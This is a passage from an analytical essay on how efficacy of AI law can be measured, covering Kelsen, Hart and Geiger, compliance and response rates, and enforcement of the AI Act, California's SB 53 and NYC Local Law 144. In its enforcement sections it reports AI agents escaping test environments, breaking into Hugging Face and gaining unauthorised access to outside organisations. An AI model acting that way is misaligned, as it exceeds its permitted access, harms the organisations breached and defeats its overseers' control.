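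Adams replies, first, that a legal system can exist with a smaller reach than it claims, as the Soviet system did in its last years, when Estonia was breaking away. Tamanaha himself says that the code in Yap controlled how the government ran and much of life in the capital, so it may have been a working legal system for those people but not for the rest. Second, if Tamanaha means that the code controlled only its own officials, Adams denies that it was law. He considers such rules more like those of a club, because law has to control a population outside its own institutions.

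The first reply is stronger because it accepts all of Tamanaha's facts and still keeps the efficacy condition. But if a legal system exists only where people are under its control, whether Yap has one depends on which people and which islands are meant, and a single national figure for efficacy would hide those differences.

### When behaviour matches the law for other reasons

Suppose researchers solved the counting problem and found that most conduct matched most laws. They still would not know how much the law had to do with it. Ramsauer argues that this difficulty goes deep, because legal theorists hold three assumptions that are hard to combine with what is known about people:

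- Law works by guiding people's conduct (the *means principle*).
- A legal system exists only if it is by and large efficacious (the *efficacy condition*).
- Law is efficacious only if it influences conduct, and a chance match is not enough (the *direction-of-fit requirement*).

An example shows why the last assumption is attractive. If three people in Springfield, Illinois, had an obscure religious code that happened to require much of what everyone in the state already does, nobody would call the code efficacious throughout Illinois, because hardly anyone would have heard of it.

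But many people have hardly heard of Illinois law either. Ramsauer collects studies going back to the 1970s in which people answered questions about the law little better than chance. In a Missouri study, fewer than one in ten employees could answer more than half the questions about dismissal law. Professionals also did poorly. In a 2008 study of more than 1,300 American schoolteachers, the average teacher correctly answered 41 per cent of the questions about pupils' rights and 39 per cent of those about teachers' rights. In another study, about half the psychotherapists surveyed outside California wrongly believed that a Californian court ruling bound them. People also tend to mistake their own moral views for the law.

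Even when people know the law, it may not influence what they do. Most people refrain from murder because it never crosses their mind, and support their children because they feel they should. In one experiment that Ramsauer cites, the prospect of criminal liability deterred participants to some extent, but the researchers observed no deterrent effect from the prospect of having to pay compensation for harm.

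Theorists cannot drop the efficacy condition, because they would then have no way to distinguish American law, which exists, from Roman law, which no longer does.

Kelsen changed his mind more than once about what makes law efficacious. In 1925 he held that law is efficacious because the thought of a penalty pressures people psychologically. He then read the sociologist of law Eugen Ehrlich, who stressed how seldom people act out of fear of legal sanctions. By the 1940s Kelsen held that a legal order is efficacious if conduct conforms to it, whatever the motive. In 1960 he distinguished a *causal* sense of efficacy, in which the thought of a norm brings about the behaviour, from a *normative* sense, in which behaviour merely corresponds to the norm. If people do what the law requires for religious reasons, he said, it is religion that is efficacious in the causal sense. Ramsauer thinks this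 distinction named the problem but did not solve it.

Some scholars read Kelsen differently. Rabanos finds him ambivalent about coercion as a motive, and argues that on his theory a legal order still depends on the pressure that organised sanctions exert simply by existing. Adams criticises Kelsen for leaving psychology out of legal philosophy altogether. Ramsauer replies that Adams has the history almost backwards, because Kelsen gave up his psychological account in response to research on how people behave.

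More recent theorists have proposed three answers. Bulygin, Peter Ingram and Adams defend a *counterfactual* one, which depends on what would happen in other circumstances. A person who keeps a contract for moral reasons still counts towards the law's efficacy if the law would be reason enough without them. So does a person who has never heard of a law, provided officials could enforce it if that person broke it. Ramsauer objects that a legal system would then count as efficacious even if the legislature had copied existing behaviour into laws that nobody knew about. Ramsauer also finds the answer circular, because officials can enforce laws only where an efficacious legal system already exists.

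The American philosopher Gerald Postema answers that people learn the law indirectly, through social customs that resemble it, without reading statutes. The surveys of legal knowledge are evidence against this, and Ramsauer argues that even if it were true, the customs would be guiding people rather than the law. A law that has to resemble existing customs may also follow behaviour more than shape it.

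Christoph Kletzer's *interpretive* answer does not require law to motivate anyone. On this view, a legal system is efficacious if people generally accept it as a scheme for classifying acts, above all acts of violence, as lawful or unlawful. Ramsauer proposes no alternative but finds this the most promising of the three answers, although it gives up the usual form of the means principle and does not explain how people can share a scheme they barely know.

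The circularity objection is serious when the existence of a whole legal system is in doubt. It is much weaker when the question concerns a single AI statute, because an observer can check whether a regulator has staff, powers and access to working courts without first settling what makes American law exist.

Large AI companies employ lawyers to follow new legislation, so the gap in knowledge may also be smaller for them than for the individuals in Ramsauer's studies. In his more recent work, Tamanaha argues that the efficacy of law lies in its use by officials, together with the legal professionals who serve people and organisations. This account fits a frontier developer fairly well, but it is less convincing for a small employer that buys hiring software and, like the schoolteachers, may not know the rules of its own field.

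### A laboratory that would have published anyway

Suppose a large laboratory in California published a safety policy in 2024, before SB 53 existed, to reassure its customers. The policy happens to contain everything the statute now requires, and the laboratory would keep it online even without the law.

If nobody at the laboratory has heard of SB 53, its behaviour is conformity. But in a company of this size, lawyers have probably read the statute and checked the policy against it. That makes the behaviour compliance, even though the law has not changed what the laboratory does. It is obedience only if the managers publish the policy because the law requires it. Adams uses "obedience" more broadly, for anyone who treats the law as a decisive reason, even if other reasons would have led to the same action.

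Theorists disagree about whether SB 53 is efficacious in this case. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Adams criticises, thinks that people obey a law only if it makes a causal difference to what they do. If the lawyers know of SB 53 but the managers act only to reassure customers, the answers come out as follows:

| View | Is SB 53 efficacious here? |
|---|---|
| Kelsen in 1925 | No, because fear of a penalty did not move the laboratory |
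| Kelsen in the 1940s | Yes, because its conduct matches the law |
| Kelsen in 1960 | Yes in the normative sense, no in the causal sense |
| Schauer | No, because the law made no difference |
| Adams | Yes, if the state could enforce the duty against the laboratory |

The laboratory would count as a success in a compliance rate, which is correct if the aim is to record how many developers meet the duty, but it would be a mistake to credit SB 53 with the laboratory's policy. This problem could be common with AI rules, because lawmakers sometimes require what leading companies have already promised. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for example, preceded SB 53 by more than a year.

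The statute may still matter to the laboratory later. Before SB 53, the laboratory could have withdrawn its policy whenever it liked. Now withdrawing it would break the law, even if customers lose interest in safety next year. The counterfactual answer has difficulties as a theory of legal systems, but it accounts for this change better than a count of published policies does.

### AI statutes, treaties and pledges

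The AI Act, SB 53 and Local Law 144 all belong to legal systems that are by and large efficacious for reasons unrelated to AI. If every developer and employer ignored all three, people would still make contracts, pay taxes and take their disputes to court. On Ramsauer's test, AI regulation would be at most one failing area in a legal system that largely works. Low compliance therefore gives no reason to doubt that an AI statute is valid. The statute stops being law if the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or its term runs out. In the few places that recognise desuetude, it can also stop being law through disuse.

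The dead-letter argument therefore fails, and Kelsen's efficacy condition cannot be used to test whether a single AI rule is valid. Nor does it set a minimum level of compliance for such a rule. A researcher who finds that 30 per cent of employers have published their audits cannot say that Local Law 144 has fallen below the level of efficacy that law requires, because that level applies to legal systems and has no agreed number. The researcher can still say that the law has poor efficacy among employers, using "efficacy" to describe how far people follow one rule.

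Adams observes that international law lacks courts with compulsory jurisdiction, so it depends more on obedience than national law does and its existence is more fragile. But the efficacy condition applies to international law as a whole, not to each treaty. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force for them, because international law requires states to keep their treaties. If one of those states neglected it, the state would be breaking a valid obligation, just like an employer who ignores a valid local law.

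Voluntary commitments are different, because no wider legal system keeps them in existence when companies stop observing them. According to Rabanos, Kelsen thought that a social order without rewards or penalties rests on voluntary obedience. Hart's account of simple social rules fits these commitments better than his account of law does. His example is the rule that men take off their hats in church. The rule exists only as long as people generally do so and treat it as a standard. Once this is established, there is no separate question of whether the rule is valid.

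The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a signed document, which would still exist if all sixteen companies ignored it, and critics could still accuse the companies of breaking their word. Whether the commitments continued to work as shared rules would depend on what the companies did and how others responded. There is no agreed level of compliance needed for this, but the reaction to a breach is good evidence. If one company failed to publish its promised framework, and the other signatories and the governments that hosted the summit objected, they would be treating the commitment as a standard. If several companies failed to publish and nobody objected, it would be hard to say that the commitment still worked as a rule.

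## How enforcement counts towards efficacy

When a company breaks an AI rule and a regulator fines it, the rule has failed to guide the company, but officials have applied the rule. The fine counts towards efficacy on Kelsen's definition, but Hart counts only obedience. Hart took this view from the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, and held that efficacy requires people to generally obey laws that impose duties, or at least not generally disobey them.

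Hart was writing about whole legal systems, but anyone describing how well a single AI rule is doing faces the same choice.

### Obedience or punishment

Adams sides with Kelsen. His main example is the United States, which imprisons an unusually large share of its people. If only obedience mattered, every prisoner would count against the efficacy of American law, yet nobody thinks American law is weak because it has so many prisoners. But fewer than one American in a hundred is in prison, which weakens the example. Hart could reply that Americans generally obey the law and that his condition is met.

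Adams has a better argument, which compares two countries where most people break most laws. In the first country the courts reliably punish offenders, while in the second they are powerless. Hart has to say that neither country still has a legal system. Adams thinks this is wrong about the first country, whose legal system is unhealthy but plainly working.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron worries that such a country would be hard to distinguish from one under an occupying army. He thinks law does not govern people who conform only as cats and dogs do, because of leashes and kicks. Adams replies that enforcement differs from mere force because it responds to the breach of a rule set beforehand and follows a formal procedure.

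That may settle what counts as law, but there is also a practical case for Hart's view. He thought that law mainly functions outside the courts, where people use it to guide and plan their lives. A duty to contain a dangerous model during testing is meant to stop it from escaping, and a fine imposed a year later does not help the company whose servers the model broke into. Adams accepts that criminal law is meant to prevent crime, but he treats that aim as separate from whether the law is in force.

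Adams also amends Kelsen's account so that officials need only be able to impose the sanction. This distinguishes a prosecutor who decides not to pursue an offence from one who cannot. The amendment is sensible for legal systems, but it makes the efficacy of a single rule harder to observe, because a regulator that has never acted may be showing restraint or may have no inspectors.

### Two figures instead of one

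Kelsen's definition can be expressed as the share of cases in which companies either comply or face an official response. If *c* is the compliance rate and *r* is the *response rate*, meaning the share of breaches that officials respond to, this share is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

Suppose two rules each bind 100 companies. Ninety companies comply with the first rule, and officials ignore the ten breaches. Only twenty comply with the second, but officials penalise seventy of the eighty that do not. If efficacy is the share of cases in which a company either complies or is penalised, both rules score 0.9. The same score can therefore describe a rule that most companies follow without enforcement and one that most companies ignore until they are caught.

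It is better to report *c* and *r* separately, because researchers then do not have to settle the philosophical dispute before they publish. A reader who agrees with Hart can use *c* alone, and one who agrees with Kelsen can use both.

The response rate is the harder of the two to obtain because its denominator includes undiscovered breaches. It also depends on what counts as a response, since Kelsen's definition requires a sanction, whereas many regulators first respond with a letter. If there are no breaches, the response rate is undefined rather than zero.

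### The European Union since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

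According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities handle the rest. An enforcement count from one of these bodies therefore doesn't measure enforcement by the others.

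Adams's version of efficacy depends on capacity, and staff numbers give some idea of it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two groups probably overlap.

National capacity is less clear. The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. A year later, the Commission still said that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them adequate resources, and it did not say in its announcement how many had done so. The number matters because in a country without a designated authority, nobody is responsible for enforcing the ban on social scoring against most companies.

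A series of accidents first tested the AI Office's powers. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

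By early October the AI Office had sent its first requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss the loss of control of models.

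Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the EU was still preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A researcher could therefore record two investigations in October or none in December, depending on the source. Counting requests for information, formal proceedings and final decisions separately avoids this problem.

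### Were the escapes breaches of the AI Act?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market. Some legal experts argue that this exemption puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

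The text of the Act gives the Commission some support for applying it before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this is a weaker argument, since the phrase suggests a planned trial rather than a laboratory test that went wrong.

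Whether the exemption applies may also depend on the status of OpenAI's models, because it would not cover a test version that counted as a model already on the market. Stan reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, the company's flagship, while California's Attorney General describes them as experimental versions.

The response rate depends on whether the exemption applies. If it does, the escapes are not breaches of the Act and should not be counted in the denominator, so closing the files without a fine would not be a failure of enforcement. If it does not, the Commission must still show that a company broke a duty. An escape is strong evidence that something went wrong, but a provider can assess a risk carefully and still fail to prevent an escape.

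### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first prominent accusation of a violation followed in February. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required, which would breach the statute.

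OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project said was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. An outsider would have to resolve both points before counting this case as a breach.

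*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second accusation, which the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The reports on its next three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) contained no tiers, so the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches.

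OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to evaluate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

The September accusation is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can read a report and see whether it contains a tier. A missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned one internally. But as the law firm O'Melveny explains, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment with each new frontier model, so the omission needs a better explanation than OpenAI has given. Large developers must also report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and a watchdog would find it much harder to notice a breach of that duty.

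In February, the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from conduct he calls risky. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

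The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, although the case looks like the first enforcement of SB 53. The complaint may still include an argument based on SB 53, because California's unfair competition law allows a claim to rest on the breach of another statute. But an order against a public nuisance would apply nuisance law, so it should not raise the response rate for SB 53, even if it changed OpenAI's behaviour more than a $1 million penalty would.

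The complaint also shows how hard it is to count breaches. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of. Some or all of these incidents may have broken no rule. Even so, an authority can hardly calculate a response rate if the company did not notice the most serious case and the authority depends on the company to describe the rest.

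### Three regulators with no fines

By early December 2026, neither the Commission, under the rules for general-purpose models, nor California's Attorney General, under SB 53, had announced a fine. The absence of announced fines is not evidence of weak enforcement or of compliance, as the invented example below shows. Each of its three regulators supervises 100 companies. If the regulators published everything they knew, only the first row and the last two would normally be hidden from the public.

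| | Regulator A | Regulator B | Regulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in breach | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Companies inspected | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Breaches found | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Breaches settled informally | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance rate | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Response rate | no value | 0% | 50% |

Regulator A has no breaches to punish. Regulator B never looks for breaches, so it would report no fines however badly its companies behaved. Regulator C finds half of the breaches and persuades the companies to correct them without a formal penalty. Its response rate would be zero under Kelsen's strict wording because it imposes no sanctions, but its companies may well take it more seriously than a rate of zero would imply.

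B differs from the other two in how many inspections it carried out, and A differs from C in how many breaches it found. How a regulator chooses whom to inspect also matters. If five of A's companies were in breach, a random sample of 50 would miss all five less than 3% of the time, but if only one were in breach, the sample would miss it half the time. If A inspected only companies that volunteered, finding no breaches would be much weaker evidence of compliance. Inspectors can also overlook breaches at the companies they inspect, as the State Comptroller found in New York.

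For C, the useful extra figures are the number of informal settlements and the share in which someone later checked that the company had corrected the problem. Without that check, a settlement may have involved only an exchange of letters and no correction. Figures on complaints also help if they include how many the regulator received, how many it examined and why it closed them.

The Commission has asked companies for information and rejected some of what they volunteered, so it is not in B's position. It may resemble C, or it may still be at an early stage, as four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and it could publish the number of reports and their outcomes without revealing who made them.

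California's enforcement is harder to assess because the Attorney General's office does not comment on possible investigations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office examined the Midas Project's accusations and found no breach, is still examining them, or never took them up. A published annual count of SB 53 complaints received, examined and closed would distinguish these possibilities without naming a company.

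## Counting compliance as a rate

In 1947 the German sociologist Theodor Geiger proposed that the binding force of a norm is a measurable quantity. He was measuring efficacy, not legal validity. Röhl's *Rechtssoziologie*, a German textbook on the sociology of law, calls this efficacy "factual" validity.

### Geiger's ratio

Geiger considered every situation in which a norm calls for a certain behaviour. At a parking meter, for example, a driver may pay, not pay and get a ticket, or not pay and go unpunished. Geiger's ratio, *e*, is the share of these situations that end in compliance or a sanction. The remaining share, *i*, is breaches without consequences, so *e* and *i* add up to 1.

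In Röhl's worked example, 680 cars stop at 200 parking meters while somebody watches. 435 drivers pay as the rule requires. The other 245 pay nothing or overstay, and 75 of them receive a ticket or a warning. So:

*e* = (435 + 75) / 680 = 0.75

*i* = 170 / 680 = 0.25

Kelsen's definition of efficacy gives the same result, here from a compliance rate of 64% and a response rate of 31%.

Geiger treated the result as a probability. A ratio of 0.75 means that whenever someone parks, the rule has a 75% chance of taking effect, through either a payment or a penalty. It doesn't mean that the rule binds three drivers in four.

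Röhl considers the ratio too coarse. Suppose a limit of 50 kilometres an hour brings typical speeds in towns down from 80 to 60. Hardly anyone keeps to the limit, so *e* is low unless the police penalise many speeders, yet the rule has changed how people drive. The ratio also leaves out private sanctions. A department store may ban a shoplifter without calling the police, and Röhl thinks such arrangements work smoothly only because the state could still prosecute.

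Someone also has to decide whether each case counts as compliance. Geiger thought that observers could count acts of compliance and sanctions, but, as *L’efficacia del diritto nelle Vorstudien di Theodor Geiger, spunti e riflessioni* (Damiani di Vergada Franzetti, 2021) emphasises, he also held that whether an act is a breach depends on how people interpret the norm, and that interpretations differ and change. This matters a great deal when a law covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, though hardly at all for a parking meter.

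### Powers that nobody uses

Joseph Raz criticised this way of thinking in chapter 9 of *The Concept of a Legal System* (1970). He doubted that acts of obedience could be sensibly counted, and he objected that the efficacy condition leaves out how people use their legal powers. Laws not only impose duties but also enable people to make contracts, write wills and bring lawsuits. If nobody in a country broke a law, made a contract or went to court, the country would have a perfect record of obedience even though much of its law went unused.

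Röhl raises a similar problem for Geiger's ratio, which fails for rules that only give people an option. For instance, German law lets landowners create a type of mortgage payable to whoever holds the document. Landowners almost never do this, but they break no rule by not doing it, so there is nothing to put into the ratio.

Unused powers can matter for AI rules too. New York City has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. Nobody has a duty to complain, so a compliance rate would not measure whether job applicants use their power to complain. According to Hoodline (2026), the State Comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints about the software the law covers.

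### Occasions nobody can count

Calculating Geiger's ratio requires counting every situation in which the norm applied. Officials record sanctions in court files and statistics, and criminologists have ways to estimate hidden crime. Röhl thinks it is often almost harder to count the occasions on which people complied. For example, people who leave home nearly always have a chance to steal something, and each time they don't, they comply with the law against theft.

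Suppose a shopper visits a shop a hundred times, walks past 5,000 items on each visit and steals one item in total. If each visit counts as an occasion to comply, the shopper complied with the law against theft 99% of the time. If each item counts as one, the figure is 99.9998%. The shopper's behaviour doesn't determine which figure is right. Criminologists usually avoid the problem by reporting thefts per 100,000 inhabitants, which is useful but isn't a compliance rate.

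Compliance is easier to count when a duty arises from a definite event. The AI Act requires a summary of training data for each general-purpose model, so a researcher can list the models on the market and check whether each has a summary. The Act's ban on social scoring, like the law against theft, has no definite set of occasions to count, because a company could practise social scoring on any day and against any customer. California's duty to report critical safety incidents arises from definite events, but often only the company knows they have happened.

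The compliance rate for Local Law 144 can be calculated among employers that use hiring tools or among all employers. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, described the law to the City Council as a prohibition on using hiring tools without a recent bias audit, so an employer that uses no such tools complies with it. Suppose 1,000 employers hire in the city, 100 of them use tools that the law covers, and 20 of those have published an audit. The compliance rate is 20% among users of the tools and 92% among all employers, counting the 900 that don't use them.

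The lower figure is more informative, since most people who ask about compliance want to know what users of these tools do. But it can rise without any new audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. If 40 of the 80 employers without an audit stopped using the tools, the rate among users would rise from 20% to 33%.

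Compliance could also be counted in units other than the employer. *Null Compliance* points out that the law sets a penalty per violation but doesn't specify whether a violation concerns a system, an applicant or a job posting. An employer that screens 10,000 people with one unaudited tool could have committed one violation or 10,000.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* reports an attempt to count compliance with Local Law 144 from outside the companies. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. They had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, roughly as long as a determined job seeker might. They did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

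When the researchers checked the documents that students had flagged as possible audit reports, fewer than a third were audit reports. Large employers' websites mixed audit reports with privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits, and some apparent notices stated that the employer did not use the tools.

| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5.2%) | 12 (4.5%) |
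| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (4.6%) | 13 (3.3%) |

Eleven employers had posted both an audit report and a notice. On these figures, two others had posted a notice but no audit report that the researchers could find. Those two come closest to a visible breach, because the notice tells applicants that the employer uses such a tool.

The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, but the list itself was not a random sample of New York employers. It consisted largely of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with leading providers of internships and the employers from a pilot study. The pilot had already found 14 employers with published audits. If all 14 were on the list, a random draw of 391 would include about eleven of them on average. More than half of the 18 reports could therefore belong to employers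 already found in the pilot, and the share of ordinary employers with a report could be well below 4.6%.

### Why a report may be missing

The searches found no audit report for 373 of the 391 employers, so these employers count as cases of null compliance. The term describes what the public can know about an employer, not a third condition between complying and breaking the law. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice, and their legal consequences differ.

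| Explanation | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has had an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
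| It sends its notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The third explanation is especially hard to check. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using identical software could have different duties if one weights the score at 60% and the other at 40%. An applicant cannot see these weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view that it is exempt.

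Employers use this discretion. The nonprofit Consumer Reports emailed employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

There is also evidence that some employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. In a companion interview study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken its report offline before the students began searching. An archived copy showed impact ratios below four-fifths, a common warning sign of discrimination, for two demographic groups.

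An employer with bad audit results has a financial reason to keep them private. At $1,500 a day, a single violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below four-fifths, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the gap, but the study cannot rule out mistaken measurements or unusually fair tools.

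### Anything from 4.6% to 100%

Dividing 18 by 391 gives 4.6%, but this is a compliance rate only if the law binds all 391 employers. If it binds a share *s* of them, including the 18 that published, the rate is 18 / (391 × *s*).

| Share of employers bound (*s*) | Number bound | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 391 | 4.6% |
| One half | about 196 | 9.2% |
| One quarter | about 98 | 18.4% |
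| One tenth | about 39 | 46% |
| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

The student searches give no reason to prefer one row to another, because their results are consistent with both a law that nearly everyone ignores and a law that everyone follows.

Sampling error is small compared with the range in the table. If the 391 were a random sample from a much larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the share that had published would run from about 2.9% to 7.2%. Checking ten times as many employers and finding the same share would narrow this to about 4.0% to 5.3%. It would not narrow the range in the table, which comes from not knowing how many employers the law binds. Reporting only the confidence interval would make the result look far more precise than it is.

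The numerator can also be wrong. Employers sometimes publish audits when the law does not require them to, out of caution or to improve their reputation, and those cases should not count towards a compliance rate. The count is also likely to leave out some audits, since the emails to employers turned up two audit reports that the searches had missed.

Three of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, about 12%, said the law affected them in some way. Using 12% for *s* in the formula gives a compliance rate of about 40%. This estimate is unreliable because few employers replied, and those that did may be unusual. A more basic problem is that their answers are their own opinions about whether the law binds them. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt would lower the estimate of *s* and so raise the estimated compliance rate.

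Industry figures suggest the opposite. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and contrasted this with an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use automated hiring software. If the law bound every company that uses such software, compliance among them would be only about 2%. But the law does not cover every use of hiring software, and some of these companies may not use theirs for jobs in the city. The share with a duty to publish could therefore be much smaller than 98%.

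### Thirty-two companies that did publish

The denominator is much less of a problem for employers that have published a bias audit, because they have usually accepted that the law applies to them. The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit covered such a group. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies identified in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union as having posted bias audits, and had found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same bias audits and identified at least 17 potential problems.

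The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. They concern the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. If there were exactly 17, at most 17 of the 32 companies (53%) broke the law, and the true share could be much lower. The Comptroller called the violations potential because nobody had fully investigated them.

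Even so, the two counts give very different compliance rates. The agency's one finding implies that at least 31 of the 32 companies, or 97%, had complied. If the Comptroller's 17 findings each concerned a different company and were all correct, the rate would be 47%. Both sets of reviewers had the same documents, so the count depended on who interpreted the rule, a difficulty Geiger recognised. Statisticians can correct a rate for inspectors' errors, but only if they know how often inspectors make them. Here the agency had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

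The findings also affect how to read the student study, in which students recorded whether an employer had posted an audit report, not whether the auditor was independent or the calculations followed the rules. Some of the 18 employers may therefore have posted a report without meeting the duty to publish a proper audit.

Both results are weak evidence about employers that have published nothing. The 32 listed companies had already met the law's most visible requirement, so their compliance is probably better than average. Enforcement has been rare, so Geiger's ratio for Local Law 144 would be barely higher than the plain compliance rate.

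### Few complaints

The city told the Comptroller in response that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Six months earlier, Mayuga had told the City Council that the agency had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". She also said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer. If real callers fared no better, the two complaints the agency received would mean that people tried to make about eight. Eight is still very few for a city of more than eight million people, so misdirected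 calls are probably not the main explanation. Most applicants cannot know that software scored them, let alone how heavily the employer weighted the score.

The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and accepted another in part. It promised to track complaints properly, get technical advice and check whether companies renew their audits each year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report. The promised changes should improve the review of companies that publish audits or attract complaints, but the rejected recommendations were the most likely to provide information about the majority of employers, which do neither.

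The city has since changed course in some respects. A bill that Hoodline described in May 2026 would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight within the agency, with an online portal for complaints. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how automated employment tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the agency's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has stressed enforcing existing laws against AI companies. According to WilmerHale, the agency's new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for data-driven investigations.

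### Finding the denominator

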